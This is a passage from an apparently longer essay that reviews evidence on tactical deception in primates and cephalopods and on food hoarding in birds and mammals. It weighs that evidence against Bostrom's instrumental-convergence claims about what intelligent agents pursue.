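Experiments and systematic observation avoid some of the problems with anecdotes, because researchers decide beforehand what to count. These studies have confirmed that primates conceal things and give misleading signals. In monkeys, though, the behavior has often turned out to be simpler than it appeared in field reports.

Lower-ranking macaques often mate where the alpha male can't see them. *Tactical deception to hide sexual behaviour* (Overduin-de Vries, Spruijt and colleagues, 2015) examines how much understanding this takes and distinguishes three levels of tactical deception. At level 1, an animal uses an action in an unusual context and benefits while a misinformed rival loses out, but it may only have learned that the action works. At level 1.5, the animal also takes into account what the rival can see. At level 2, it tries to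 manipulate what the rival knows.

Researchers watched two groups of rhesus macaques and two of long-tailed macaques for 567 hours in outdoor enclosures. They put up screens that could hide a mating pair, and one type had peepholes that let the pair watch the alpha male. Of 965 sexual interactions between females and lower-ranking males, only 14 took place near a screen, and 8 of those were on the side the alpha male could see. Instead, the macaques moved away from the alpha male, and both males and females were about five meters farther from him during sexual behavior than at other times.

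The monkeys sat on the screens and played around them, so fear of the screens does not explain the result. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues conclude that the macaques had probably learned from experience that mating goes better at a distance, which is level 1. Whiten and Byrne also count concealment as tactical deception, though moving away, like most cache protection, limits what a rival can notice without giving it a false signal. The study does not show that macaques are incapable of more, and the same team had earlier found evidence of perspective-taking in long-tailed macaques that were competing for food. Hiding a mating requires two animals to get behind the screen together, which may have happened by chance too rarely for the macaques to discover that it worked.

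Tufted capuchins in Argentina offer a clearer case of a misleading signal. These monkeys give a call named a hiccup when they meet a wild cat or a snake. In earlier experiments at Iguazú National Park, Brandon Wheeler put pieces of banana on hanging platforms, where dominant monkeys could easily keep the food to themselves. Low-ranking monkeys then gave hiccups when no predator was present. Some listeners ran higher into the trees, and the caller could reach the fruit.

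But listeners often ignored these calls. They were less likely to flee from a hiccup during competition over food than at other times, although they looked around about as often. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, tested whether false alarms sound different from genuine ones. They recorded hiccups around the platforms and genuine alarms, which they prompted mostly by showing the monkeys a model ocelot. The acoustic differences were minimal. Monkeys that were not competing for food reacted to recordings of both kinds of call at the same rate. The situation, rather than the sound, evidently made the monkeys skeptical.

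The listeners may not have been skeptical of the caller, though. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt point out that monkeys at a feeding site might ignore all signals. The caller's motive is just as uncertain. Capuchins also give hiccups when another monkey attacks or threatens them, so a low-ranking monkey that can see bananas but can't reach them might call because it is agitated. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt describe the false alarms as "functionally deceptive", meaning that the listener's usual response harms the listener in that context, whether or not the caller intends this.

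Similar calls occur in a monkey from another continent. For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023) filmed a free-ranging band in China with ten cameras around a feeding site and found evidence of deceptive alarms, most often from adult females. Listeners in this band showed no direct sign of a counterstrategy, and they responded to alarms more often when competition was high.

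The best experimental evidence for something more sophisticated comes from chimpanzees. In 2006 Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello reported that chimpanzees competing with a person for food approached it by routes the person could not see. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues place this at level 2, because the chimpanzees made detours that concealed their intention to hide. Alicia Melis, Call and Tomasello reported the same year that chimpanzees conceal what others could hear as well as what they could see. A learned rule about which way a competitor is facing might explain why the chimpanzees chose hidden routes, but it explains the detours and the quiet less easily. But an animal might also approach indirectly because it wants the food and wants to avoid the person.

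A male chimpanzee called Santino, at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, seems to have prepared a deception in advance. He had collected stones for years and thrown them at visitors during dominance displays. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* (Osvath and Karvonen, 2012) reports that when the 2010 season opened, he displayed aggressively three times with pieces of concrete in his hand, and each time the guide moved the visitors back before he could throw. When the group returned about three hours later, he walked toward them calmly with two pieces in his hand, stopped to take a bite from an apple floating in the moat, and threw once he was in range. The next day he put a heap of hay near the visitors' area and hid projectiles under it. He came to prefer using hiding places of this kind.

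Santino built the hay heap while the visitors were away, so he seems to have been acting for a result he expected. Bostrom's claim about what agents will pursue requires this kind of evidence. But Santino is one animal, and he may only have learned that people back off when he displays or when they can see a stone. Osvath and Karvonen say that no single study had unequivocally shown mind reading in animals. Some researchers think the studies together imply that chimpanzees and some corvids take others' goals and perspectives into account, while critics think learned rules about behavior are enough to explain the results.

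If learning from reward is enough for level 1, deception should not be confined to animals with large brains. Overduin-de Vries and colleagues conclude this about hidden mating. They also cite an experiment on whether brown lemurs, which belong to the branch with no field records, can learn to deceive a human competitor, and they attribute most such results in monkeys, lemurs and fish to reward learning. In *Catch me if you can* (2024), d'Isa, Parsons and colleagues describe wild striped mice they filmed near Warsaw. In 21 of 143 encounters, a mouse hid beside the only entrance to a box, let its pursuer run past and slipped out behind it. D'Isa and colleagues think the behavior may be intentional, though a mouse could also learn it because it works as an escape.

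### When deceiving pays

If many animals can learn to deceive, it is more useful to ask when deception benefits them. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) studies this with a mathematical model in which animals meet in pairs and each can either help the other or refuse. An animal that helps loses c, and the animal it helps gains b.

There are three strategies. Conditional cooperators try to help only partners that also help. Honest defectors never help and do nothing to hide it. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they disguise this, perhaps by waiting until nobody is watching. The disguise reduces their payoff by d.

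Cooperators sometimes make mistakes, so they help even an obvious defector in a proportion s of their meetings. A deceiver goes unrecognized with probability q. A cooperator therefore helps a deceiver if the disguise works, or if it fails and the cooperator makes a mistake anyway. The chance of one or the other is q + (1 − q)s, which equals q + s − qs. The average payoff from a meeting depends on both parties:

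| Strategy | Meeting a cooperator | Meeting a deceiver | Meeting an honest defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | b − c | −c(q + s − qs) | −cs |
| Tactical deceiver | b(q + s − qs) − d | −d | −d |
| Honest defector | bs | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that nearly every animal is a conditional cooperator. Cooperators then earn b − c, because they help their partners and their partners help them. A rare deceiver also meets almost nobody but cooperators, so it earns b(q + s − qs) − d. Deceivers will spread if they earn more than the cooperators around them:

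b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c

Rearranging this gives c − d > b(1 − q)(1 − s). The left side is what a deceiver saves by disguising itself instead of helping. The right side is the value of the help it misses when cooperators detect the disguise.

McNally and Jackson illustrate the model with b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, so cooperators earn 1 when nearly everyone cooperates. If q is 0.8, a deceiver gets help in 84 percent of its meetings, which is worth 1.26, so deceivers can invade if d is below 0.26. If q is 0.5, a deceiver gets help in 60 percent of its meetings, which is worth 0.9, so deceivers can't invade even if d is zero. When d is zero, deceivers can invade only if q is above about 0.58. An honest defector would earn only 0.3, so it can't invade in either case.

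However, a successful invasion does not last if q stays the same. Once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, every animal loses d and none receives help, so an honest defector, whose payoff is 0, does better. Honest defectors then take over, and both cooperation and deception disappear. Cooperators and deceivers cannot form a stable mixture either. Cooperators gain most from meeting one another, so they do better relative to deceivers as they become more common, and any mixture moves toward all cooperators or all deceivers.

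Deception can persist if it works less well as it becomes common, for example because cooperators learn to spot it. In McNally and Jackson's simplest version, q equals one minus the proportion of deceivers. A rare deceiver then fools nearly everyone and invades whenever deceiving costs less than helping. As deceivers multiply, cooperators catch more of them and the advantage shrinks. A lone cooperator in a population of deceivers is almost never fooled and loses only cs, so cooperators can return if d is greater than cs. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the payoffs leave no doubt about it.)

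With the same values of b, c and s and a deception cost of 0.2, the two strategies have equal payoffs when about 68 percent of the animals are cooperators and 32 percent are deceivers. Honest defectors can't invade this mixture because cooperators recognize them too easily. If the deception cost is below 0.05, though, deceivers get higher payoffs than cooperators in every mixture, cooperation collapses as before, and deception doesn't survive either. Deception also disappears from the model if its cost is too high.

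The capuchins that ignored alarm calls near bananas showed roughly the skepticism that the model requires. They responded to the situation, though, and nobody has shown that they also responded to how common false alarms had become. Alarm calls may also keep working because, as Wheeler and Hammerschmidt point out, ignoring a genuine alarm can be fatal while fleeing from a false one does little harm, so listeners may do best to tolerate a good deal of deceit.

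### Cooperation and deception in 24 species

The model suggests that animals with more ways of cooperating should deceive more, because each form of cooperation gives cheats something else to exploit. McNally and Jackson tested this on 24 primate species: 3 prosimians (lemurs and similar primates), 7 New World monkeys, 10 Old World monkeys and 4 apes. They took deception records from Byrne and Whiten's 1990 catalogue and from later publications. They scored each species' cooperativeness from 0 to 3, with one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and caring for other animals' young.

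Their phylogenetic comparative analysis also controlled for neocortex ratio (neocortex size divided by the size of the rest of the brain) and the number of papers about each species. In records from free-ranging animals, more cooperative species deceived more (β = 0.96, p = 0.010), where β is the estimated increase in log(deception rate + 1) per point of cooperativeness. Neocortex ratio did not predict deception once cooperativeness was in the analysis (p = 0.20). The pattern was the same when they added records from captive animals (p = 0.005 for cooperativeness and 0.93 for neocortex ratio) and when they used absolute neocortex volume instead of the ratio.

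The large-brained primates in Byrne and Corp's study may therefore deceive more mainly because they cooperate in more ways, which gives them more to gain from deceit. For instrumental convergence, this would make deception less a general product of intelligence than a response to partners who reward cooperation and can't always detect cheats. But the analysis does not rule out a separate effect of the brain. In the free-ranging data, the estimate for neocortex ratio was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.63, which is consistent with anything from a slight negative effect to a large positive one.

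The cooperativeness score also fits the model only roughly. McNally and Jackson's argument concerns animals that help only those who help them, but the score records whether a species shares food or looks after others' young, regardless of whether that help depends on being helped in return.

McNally and Jackson acknowledge that their data are weak. The deception records are almost all anecdotes, open to conscious and unconscious bias, and the cooperation records may be biased too. They describe the comparison as "initial support of our hypothesis, rather than an authoritative test". Researchers who already think of a species as socially sophisticated may be quicker to notice and report both its alliances and its tricks, which could produce the correlation even if evolution played no part. Correcting for the number of papers on each species doesn't remove this bias, because it only adjusts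 for how much the species has been studied.

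## False signals in cuttlefish and octopuses

Monkeys and apes mislead companions they live with for years. Most cephalopods live alone and survive only a few years, so they have few lasting relationships to exploit. Some still use their skin to send false signals to members of their own species.

### Changing color, and why hiding is not enough

Tiny sacs of pigment called chromatophores cover the skin of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, with up to 230 in a square millimeter. Each sac expands or contracts, so together they work rather like pixels. Other cells reflect light, and small muscles raise bumps that change the skin's texture. Lane and Clayton (2025), in *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods*, explain that nerves control the chromatophores directly, so a pattern can change in about a tenth of a second. Reptiles and fish that change their camouflage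 are all much slower. Cuttlefish match colored backgrounds well enough to fool predators even though they are colorblind, and biologists still don't know how.

Camouflage misleads predators and prey, but it is not tactical deception when an animal just matches its background. The pattern's normal function is to hide the animal, and biologists have traditionally treated it as an automatic response to the surroundings. The behavioral scientist Robert Mitchell divided deception into four levels, which d'Isa and colleagues summarize. At the first level, the deceptive feature is fixed and always present, like the spots on a daisy that attract male flies because they resemble females. At the second, a particular stimulus triggers an inborn response, as when a mouse smells a predator and freezes. At the third, an animal has learned from reward that an act works. It intends to deceive only at the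 fourth. Background matching fits the second level.

### Two messages at once

Mourning cuttlefish live along the east coast of Australia and gather in groups with more males than females. *It pays to cheat* (Brown, Garwood and Williamson, 2012) reports that a male swimming between a female and a rival may display the striped male courtship pattern on the side facing the female and a female's pattern on the side facing the rival. The rival apparently sees two females and does not interrupt.

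Live Science's *Tricky Cuttlefish Put on Gender-Bending Disguise* reports that the team had photographs of 108 groups, including 138 males, taken over six years for other research. Males gave the double display in 39 percent of the groups with two males and one female, and never in any other kind of group. The Royal Society's *Why it pays to cheat when courting a cuttlefish* (2012) reports that the team also saw the display in the laboratory. At least twice, the deceiver mated with the female beside his rival. National Geographic's *Cuttlefish woos female and dupes male with split-personality skin* also describes a case in which the deception failed and the rival moved in to challenge the deceiver.

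This is better evidence than most of the primate records because the photographs also show how often males did not deceive. Bernstein objected to anecdotes because nobody had counted such cases. Still, the display does not perfectly fit the definition of tactical deception, because the pattern is normal for the species rather than for the individual male. A chimpanzee that walks away from a box of bananas is doing something it often does honestly, but it is hard to see what honest use a male cuttlefish has for a female's courtship pattern.

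Culum Brown, who led the study, considers the male's choice of audience a sign of intelligence. When two rivals are nearby, one of them is more likely to see through the disguise and attack. A male near two females courts both, perhaps because it is too hard to show everyone the right pattern.

A fixed rule could produce the same record, however. A male might have an innate rule that applies only when he has a female on one side and a single male on the other, and that makes him show courtship stripes to the female and a female pattern to the male. He would then never give the double display in any other company, and he could follow the rule without any idea of what his rival believes. A third onlooker may make the display impossible to arrange, because the displaying male has only two sides. Observing him with both rivals on the same side would be a better test, since one false pattern could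 deceive both. If he still refrained, that would give some support to Brown's explanation about risk, although natural selection could also have built that caution into the rule.

The figure of 39 percent also doesn't show that males weigh up each situation. A photograph captures one moment, and a male might deceive his rival a minute later. Males might also follow a rule that depends on size. *Dynamic Courtship Signals and Mate Preferences in Sepia plangon* (2020) reports the double display in five small captive males, each between a female and a larger rival. If only the smaller male in a trio has reason to pretend, many trios would contain no deception because the larger male was the one courting.

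### Small males among the giants

Giant cuttlefish gather in their thousands each year to breed on a few shallow reefs in Spencer Gulf, South Australia. *Tactical Tentacles* reports 4 to 11 males for every female at these gatherings. Large males guard their mates and fight off challengers, and many have bite scars or missing arm tips.

*Female impersonation as an alternative reproductive strategy in giant cuttlefish* (Norman, Finn and Tregenza, 1999) describes small males that passed as females beside mating pairs. A small male pulled in the long webs that fringe a male's arms and took on a female's blotchy pattern, and the large male guarding the female did not attack him. When another large male distracted the guard, the small male approached the female and tried to mate, often successfully. Some small males switched to male display as they approached, while others stayed disguised throughout.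 If the returning guard drove the small male off, he could resume the female pattern, and the guard's aggression stopped at once.

Norman and colleagues recorded more than 20 examples of males disguised as females but had not yet made a systematic count, so their evidence is qualitative. Their best evidence that the disguise is flexible is that the same males courted females like any other male when no rival was around. In many other species, males that pass for females have female-like bodies and cannot simply change back.

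*Sexual Selection as a Driver of Shared Neural and Reproductive Mechanisms*, a 2026 review, lists sexual mimicry in hyenas, garter snakes, lizards, damselflies, butterflies and birds. Impersonating the other sex therefore does not require a large brain. Cuttlefish are unusual because they can start and stop the mimicry instantly, and a male mourning cuttlefish can also limit it to one side of his body.

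It probably makes sense for a guarding male to treat animals with a female pattern as female, because attacking them all would drive away real females. Similarly, a capuchin that ignored every suspicious alarm would sooner or later meet a real predator. Male common cuttlefish may have few other ways to tell the sexes apart. *Dramatic Fighting by Male Cuttlefish for a Female Mate* (Allen, Akkaynak and colleagues, 2017) describes a simple test in which a male gives a zebra display and treats any animal that does not return it as female. A male can therefore pass as female by not returning the display.

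Male giant cuttlefish seem to threaten each other honestly, even though they could presumably fake these displays too. *Cuttlefish do not bluff in battle* describes a 2016 study by Alexandra Schnell and colleagues, who found that rivals use a graded series of threats from which an opponent can predict an attack. An opponent can expose a bluff by fighting back, and a small male would then lose, so he is safer pretending to be an animal that other males don't want to fight.

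### Does the deceiver know what his rival sees?

*The Inner Lives of Cephalopods* (Schnell, Farndale Wright and Clayton, 2023), a research review, found no experimental evidence of perspective-taking in cephalopods, but it did find many displays that vary with the audience. The mimic octopus imitates a banded sea snake only when territorial damselfish attack it. Common cuttlefish and Caribbean reef squid make themselves look larger and more threatening to predators they might scare off, but not to the most dangerous fish or to predators that hunt by smell. An animal that understood what its enemies perceive might behave this way, but so might one with a separate response for each kind of enemy.

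Lane and Clayton came to much the same conclusion two years later. They consider the mating displays the strongest case for perspective-taking in cephalopods, but they acknowledge that a male could be responding only to where the female and the rival are. They also describe an experiment by Hough and colleagues (2016) on whether cuttlefish can learn to change their skin pattern for a reward. The experimenters lowered a contrasting probe into a black or white tank and gave a cuttlefish food if it changed its pattern within 15 seconds. Over a month, the animals in the black tank learned to do so. Those in the white tank reacted in only a third of trials and merely got used to the probe. This modest result suggests that reward can shape skin patterns, so a male might learn from experience that a disguise works, which would be Mitchell's third level.

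*Tactical deception in cephalopods* (2025), published in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution*, proposes studying how cephalopods deceive as a way to understand their minds. It distinguishes deception that follows a set pattern or conditioning from deception that an animal adjusts to the observer's identity, perspective or apparent goals. It would call the second kind tactical only if it depends on higher-level cognition. This definition is much narrower than Whiten and Byrne's, and nobody has yet shown that mourning cuttlefish meet it.

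Applying the framework requires experiments that separate what an observer knows or wants from what it is visibly doing. With mourning cuttlefish, an experimenter could keep a rival in the same place and posture while changing whether it could see the side with the false pattern. A male that understood seeing would have no reason to keep up the disguise when the rival's view was blocked, but one that followed a rule about positions would keep it up anyway. Testing the effect of the rival's identity would be harder if mourning cuttlefish cannot tell one another apart, as seems true of common cuttlefish.

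Lane and Clayton sketch a different test, in which a hungry cuttlefish would face a predator and a chance to catch prey at the same time. The experimenters would see whether it kept up a disguise, such as looking like a rock, instead of showing its usual hunting pattern. Keeping the disguise would suggest self-control, but fear might suppress the hunting pattern without any thought about what the predator sees. As of late 2026, no experiment appears to have shown perspective-taking in a cephalopod.

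Such tests also have to suit the animal. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) argues that a creature's body determines how it explores the world and therefore what it can know, and warns against treating cephalopod minds as smaller versions of our own. A cuttlefish might fail a test designed for ravens because the task makes no sense to it.

### Octopuses that hunt with fish and punch them

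The day octopus hunts by spreading the web between its arms over a rock or coral and feeling for prey underneath. Fish often follow it to catch what it flushes out. Biologists had mostly assumed that the octopus led and the fish exploited it.

For *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) filmed 13 hunts, mainly at Eilat in Israel, using two cameras to reconstruct each animal's path in three dimensions. They looked for moments when one animal moved away from another. The first animal had "pulled" the second if the second followed, and the second had "anchored" the first if the first gave up and came back. Goatfish, especially the blue form of one species, did most of the pulling, while the octopus did most of the anchoring. The goatfish found places to search, and the octopus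 decided whether and when the group would go.

The octopus also punched fish with a sudden swing of one arm, driving them to the edge of the group or out of it. Its main targets were blacktip groupers, ambush hunters that wait for others to find food. Punches were more likely when these groupers were present (P = 0.0006) or the group was moving only a short distance, and less likely when blue goatfish were present (P = 0.0011). Sampaio and colleagues interpret the punches as a way of controlling partners that contribute little.

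Octopuses seem to benefit from hunting with certain fish. An octopus hunting alone spread its web 7.6 times in 100 seconds, for an average of 4.6 seconds each time, compared with 2.4 times and an average of 13.8 seconds when it hunted with blue goatfish. The researchers could not see what the octopuses caught, so they set out structures with and without food and found that octopuses stayed longer on those with food. Octopuses nearly always covered structures that fish had already attacked, which suggests that they use the fish as scouts. The benefit of hunting with goatfish is less certain than the division of roles, because goatfish might join hunts where prey is already plentiful.

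The octopus and its partners have no common rival and fight only among themselves, so these groups are not coalitions. Schnell and colleagues point out that animals can hunt together by following simple rules, such as moving when a partner gives a particular cue, without understanding the partner's intentions. Still, although octopuses rarely cooperate with each other, they evidently make use of hunting partners and have a way to discipline them.

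### Large brains without much company

Cephalopod intelligence is hard to explain with the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis and other theories that trace intelligence to social life. Most cephalopods meet others of their kind mainly to breed, and many die after breeding once. They provide little or no parental care, so the young have few chances to learn from their elders. Cannibalism is another obstacle to social life. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found reports of it in 21 of its 79 species, with little information about the rest.

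The same study tested the idea with a phylogenetic comparative analysis that accounted for body size. Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than open-water species, by 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale (95 percent credible interval 0.08 to 1.07). Gregarious species did not have larger brains than solitary ones (estimate −0.26, interval −0.60 to 0.17), and the estimate was similar among squid and cuttlefish alone. Shallow seafloors tend to be rich in food that takes skill to find, which might make a large brain a net benefit even to an animal that has to learn everything by itself.

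Lane and Clayton consider predators the most important pressure on cephalopod intelligence, followed by competition with fish. Cephalopods evolved from ancestors with shells, and losing that protection would have favored animals that could hide or outwit an attacker. *The evolution of predator avoidance in cephalopods* (2022) also treats predation as a major influence on their camouflage and cognition.

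Brown and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the mourning cuttlefish, arguing that social life played a key role in the evolution of cephalopod minds. The brain-size comparison does not quite refute them, because it sorts species by whether they live in groups, and a species classed as solitary can still face many rivals every breeding season. But a clever mating display in a few species is weak evidence about why cephalopods as a whole have large brains. The display could easily have evolved later, as a new use for skin and nerves that had evolved for hiding.

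"Solitary" is also too strong for some species. The University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) describes octopuses signaling to one another during disputes in 52 hours of footage from a crowded site in Jervis Bay, Australia. *Natural Habitat and Wild Behaviors of the Dwarf Cuttlefish, Ascarosepion bandense* (2025) reports no direct encounters between wild dwarf cuttlefish, but some were within a meter of each other and two had possible bite scars. None of this evidence shows lasting groups like those in which primates deceive one another.

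Cuttlefish matter for instrumental convergence because they deceive without the conditions that seem to favor deception in primates. In McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers exploit animals that cooperate. A male cuttlefish instead exploits a rival that would never have helped him and only refrains from attacking females. Both cases involve a conflict of interest and a victim that would do worse if it distrusted the signal. Cuttlefish can also deceive with unusually little effort, because their skin can already produce the false signal.

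Males mimic females in giant, mourning and common cuttlefish, but the tactic may have evolved only once, since all three species belong to the genus *Sepia* and could have inherited it from a common ancestor. Even one origin so far from the primates is good evidence that deceiving a rival is useful to very different animals. It is much weaker evidence that intelligent agents will work out for themselves that deception is useful, because the cuttlefish's mimicry may be innate.

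## Which animals store food and which do not

Hoarding is the closest of the three behaviors to the resource acquisition that Bostrom predicts, but it does not require a large brain. Reed College's *Phylogeny*, which draws on a 1984 review by Smith and Reichman, reports that food storing seems to have evolved independently several times among birds, mammals and Hymenoptera (bees, wasps and ants). *Evolutionary drivers of caching behaviour in corvids* (Daw, Beheim and Wascher, 2025) also cites reports of food storing in orb-web spiders and a fiddler crab. Wild apes, however, apparently do not store food, so intelligence is a poor guide to which animals hoard.

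### One larder or many hiding places

Larder hoarders store all their food in one place, or a few places, that they can defend. O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025) give bees and hamsters as examples in *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*. Acorn woodpeckers keep a larder for the whole family group. Scatter hoarders, which typically could not defend a central store, hide each item, or a few items together, in a different place. A Clark's nutcracker hides from 20,000 to more than 100,000 seeds each autumn, according to estimates that Daw and colleagues cite.

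A defended larder can be very secure. In *Intraspecific cache pilferage by larder-hoarding red squirrels (Tamiasciurus hudsonicus)*, Donald and Boutin (2011) marked spruce cones at Kluane in Canada and found that only 14 percent of the squirrels stole any. Stolen cones made up 0.3 percent of the cones in larders. Scattered caches are much less secure. In *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior*, Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003) found that thieves often take 2 to 30 percent of them per day. At a steady 2 percent a day, about 55 percent of the caches would remain after a month. At 30 percent, only 3 percent would remain after ten days.

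Scattering its food stores protects an animal from losing everything at once. Daly, Jacobs and colleagues (1992) gave nine kangaroo rats dyed food to store and looked for the dye in the droppings of other rodents. Five of the nine had lost a lot of food to thieves, but even they had used their own caches at least as much as any single thief had.

Among mammals, hoarding is most common in rodents and carnivores. In *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals*, Mahoney and Pasch concluded from a phylogenetic comparative analysis that the first mammals to store food kept larders, and that scattering evolved later. Species with larger brains were more likely to scatter their food, while those in colder climates or denser populations were more likely to keep a larder. Intelligence may therefore affect how a mammal stores food more than whether it does. Scattering food could also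 favor the evolution of intelligence, since an animal with thousands of hiding places has more use for a good memory.

### Apes, whales and octopuses

CARTA's *Food Storage*, from a research center on human origins, reports that nobody has seen a wild ape store food. Apes generally eat as they go. Squirrel monkeys in laboratories, however, hide food spontaneously. Human foragers reportedly store food for a few days at most, while farmers store it for months. Farmers store food longer because their harvest comes all at once and much of it keeps, not because they are more intelligent.

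Wild apes rarely have food that keeps. Zuberbühler and Janmaat point out in *Foraging Cognition in Nonhuman Primates* that many primates live in forests and that most eat a lot of fruit. Soft fruit soon rots in a warm forest, which is probably one reason apes don't store it.

The only evidence that cetaceans and cephalopods do not store food is a lack of reports. Smith and Reichman's three groups do not include molluscs, and Mahoney and Pasch note that studies of mammals have concentrated on a few kinds of rodent. Observers could also easily miss an animal hiding food on the seabed. Still, there are reasons to expect little hoarding in either group. A whale can carry a large reserve as blubber, and an octopus that lives only a year or two has few lean seasons to prepare for.

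### When hiding food pays

An animal that hides food spends effort on it, and a neighbor may get the benefit. In 1978 Malte Andersson and John Krebs used game theory to work out when hoarding could evolve despite this. They concluded that hoarders must be more likely than others to recover what they hide. *The history of scatter hoarding studies* (2010) traces modern research on the subject to their paper.

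The simplest version of the argument concerns one item of food. Let v be its value when an animal eats it later, and let c be the cost of hiding it, in energy and exposure to predators. The animal that hid it has a chance p of eating it, so on average it gains pv − c. A neighbor that hides nothing has a chance r of finding and eating the same item, so it gains rv. The hoarder does better than the neighbor if pv − c > rv, or

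(p − r)v > c

Suppose a food item is worth 10 units and hiding it uses up 1. If the hoarder remembers the place, it might have a 40 percent chance of eating the item, compared with 10 percent for a neighbor. The hoarder then gains 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 units and the neighbor gains 1. If the hoarder forgets the place and each bird in a group of five has a 15 percent chance of finding the item, the hoarder gains 0.5 units and each neighbor gains 1.5. The hoarder still does better than if it had let the food go to waste, but because its neighbors gain more, hoarding will die out if they are its main competitors.

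An animal could be more likely than others to recover the food it stored, most obviously because it remembers where the food is, but also because it hid the food where others seldom go. *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding* (Zwolak, Clement and colleagues, 2021) reports that this advantage seems fairly large in birds that scatter their food. Most rodent studies find that owners are only two to four times as likely to recover a cache as an animal that doesn't know where it is.

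### How scattered stores survive thieves

Andersson and Krebs's condition compares a hoarder with the neighbors that rob it. *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding* (Smulders, 1998) uses a "game against the field", which compares a strategy with the whole population. In this model, hoarding can spread without memory or any other special way to recover food, as long as winters are very severe.

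A hoarder can gain less than its neighbors and still do better than the average bird. The forgetful bird gains 0.5 units, which is less than its four neighbors gain but more than birds gain in groups where none of them hide food. When hoarders are rare, most other birds live in such groups, so the average gain is lower than the hoarder's. A severe winter helps hoarders because it makes stored food more valuable.

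Vander Wall and Jenkins argue that many small animals can tolerate heavy theft because the thieves also store food, which the victims can steal in turn. They call this reciprocal pilferage. If all five forgetful birds hide an item, each gains 0.5 units from its own item and 1.5 from each of the other four, or 6.5 in total. If one bird stops hiding food, it gets only 6 and its neighbors get only 5 each, so it is worse off than before but better off than they are. Whether this cheating spreads depends on whether the cheat competes mainly with its own group or with the wider population.

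Jays and ravens clearly guard their caches, but if theft really evened out, they should put that effort into stealing instead. *Chickadees are selfish group members when it comes to food caching* (2010) found that chickadees hid food out of sight of a familiar group member when only that bird was watching, and used all available sites equally when no bird was watching. Reciprocal pilferage may therefore explain why some animals can bear losing food to theft, but these birds, at least, try to prevent it.

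Rank also affects whether a bird stores food, because a dominant bird can rob its subordinates with little risk of reprisal. *The Effect of Dominance on Food Hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) models a dominant and a subordinate bird that share a winter territory. If owners are no better than thieves at recovering the food they stored, the dominant should store nothing and steal instead. If owners recover four times as much of their food as a thief does, the dominant should store about 23,000 items and the subordinate about 32,000. Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals refrain from storing, which suggests that real hoarders are better than thieves at recovering their own food.

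Zwolak and colleagues add the effect of good and bad years. Beech trees produce huge seed crops in some years, called mast years, and few seeds in between. In the model, which is based mostly on yellow-necked mice, many mice die between mast years. When the next mast year comes, there are few thieves, and each mouse has more seeds than it can immediately use for breeding. Caching the extra seeds then takes little away from breeding, and the caches are fairly safe, so hoarding can evolve even when owners have only a small advantage over thieves. Corvid numbers probably rise and fall less sharply, but corvids may still benefit when there are fewer rodents to rob their caches.

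### How caching evolved in the crow family

Daw and colleagues (2025) searched the literature on 128 corvid species and surveyed people who had watched corvids in zoos or the wild. They found information on 63 species. They classed 21 as specialist cachers, which store lasting food such as seeds when it is plentiful and retrieve it much later. They classed another 34 as generalist cachers, which hide many kinds of food for short periods throughout the year. Five more store food in ways too poorly known to classify, and only three store it rarely or never.

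Three species were too few to test why some corvids do not store food. The main analysis therefore compared specialists with generalists across 50 species, allowing for shared ancestry. Specialists tended to be smaller and to live farther from the equator. Small birds burn more energy for their weight, which makes them more vulnerable when food runs short. Diet, range of habitats and number of climate types had no detectable effect. Breeding in groups rather than in territorial pairs also had no detectable effect, although the team had expected competition within groups to favor generalist caching.

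The effects of body mass and latitude are uncertain. The 95 percent interval ran from −1.59 to −0.03 for latitude and from 0.01 to 0.59 for body mass, so both nearly include zero. The simulation also produced the equivalent of only 51 independent samples for latitude and 27 for body mass, too few to estimate the ends of those intervals precisely.

Daw and colleagues also reconstructed how caching evolved in corvids, and estimate a 69 percent likelihood that the family's common ancestor was a specialist, 31 percent that it was a generalist and practically none that it stored no food. An earlier study had found that the ancestor was a moderate cacher, partly because it classified some species differently. Daw and colleagues conclude that specialist and generalist caching each evolved several times within the family, but they do not say how many gains or losses occurred.

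If the ancestor stored food, one to three losses would be enough to explain the three species that rarely or never store it. But the real number could be much higher, because the team found no records for 65 species and observers are more likely to report that a bird hid food than that it didn't.

### Tits that hoard and tits that do not

Tits and chickadees offer a better comparison because some species in the family hoard heavily and other well-studied species never hoard. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reviews the differences. A willow tit may store 50,000 or more items a year, while great tits and blue tits store nothing.

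The great tit is intelligent. In Britain, great and blue tits learned to open milk bottles and drink the cream, and they seem to have invented this independently in at least 89 places. Great tits also lure bees out of their hives in winter by drumming on the front. In one test of self-control, a bird sees food in a transparent tube and must reach it through the open end instead of pecking at the wall. Great tits succeeded in 68 percent of their first ten attempts and blue tits in 52 percent. After living with similar tubes for three days, great tits improved to 80 percent, but blue tits hardly improved.

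Great tits can remember where other birds hide food. When captive great tits and marsh tits watched a marsh tit store food, the great tits remembered the places much better than the marsh tits did, although marsh tits store food themselves. Brodin has also received three reports of great tits giving false alarm calls at feeders to scare other birds away. If those reports are right, the great tit uses deception to get food but does not store it.

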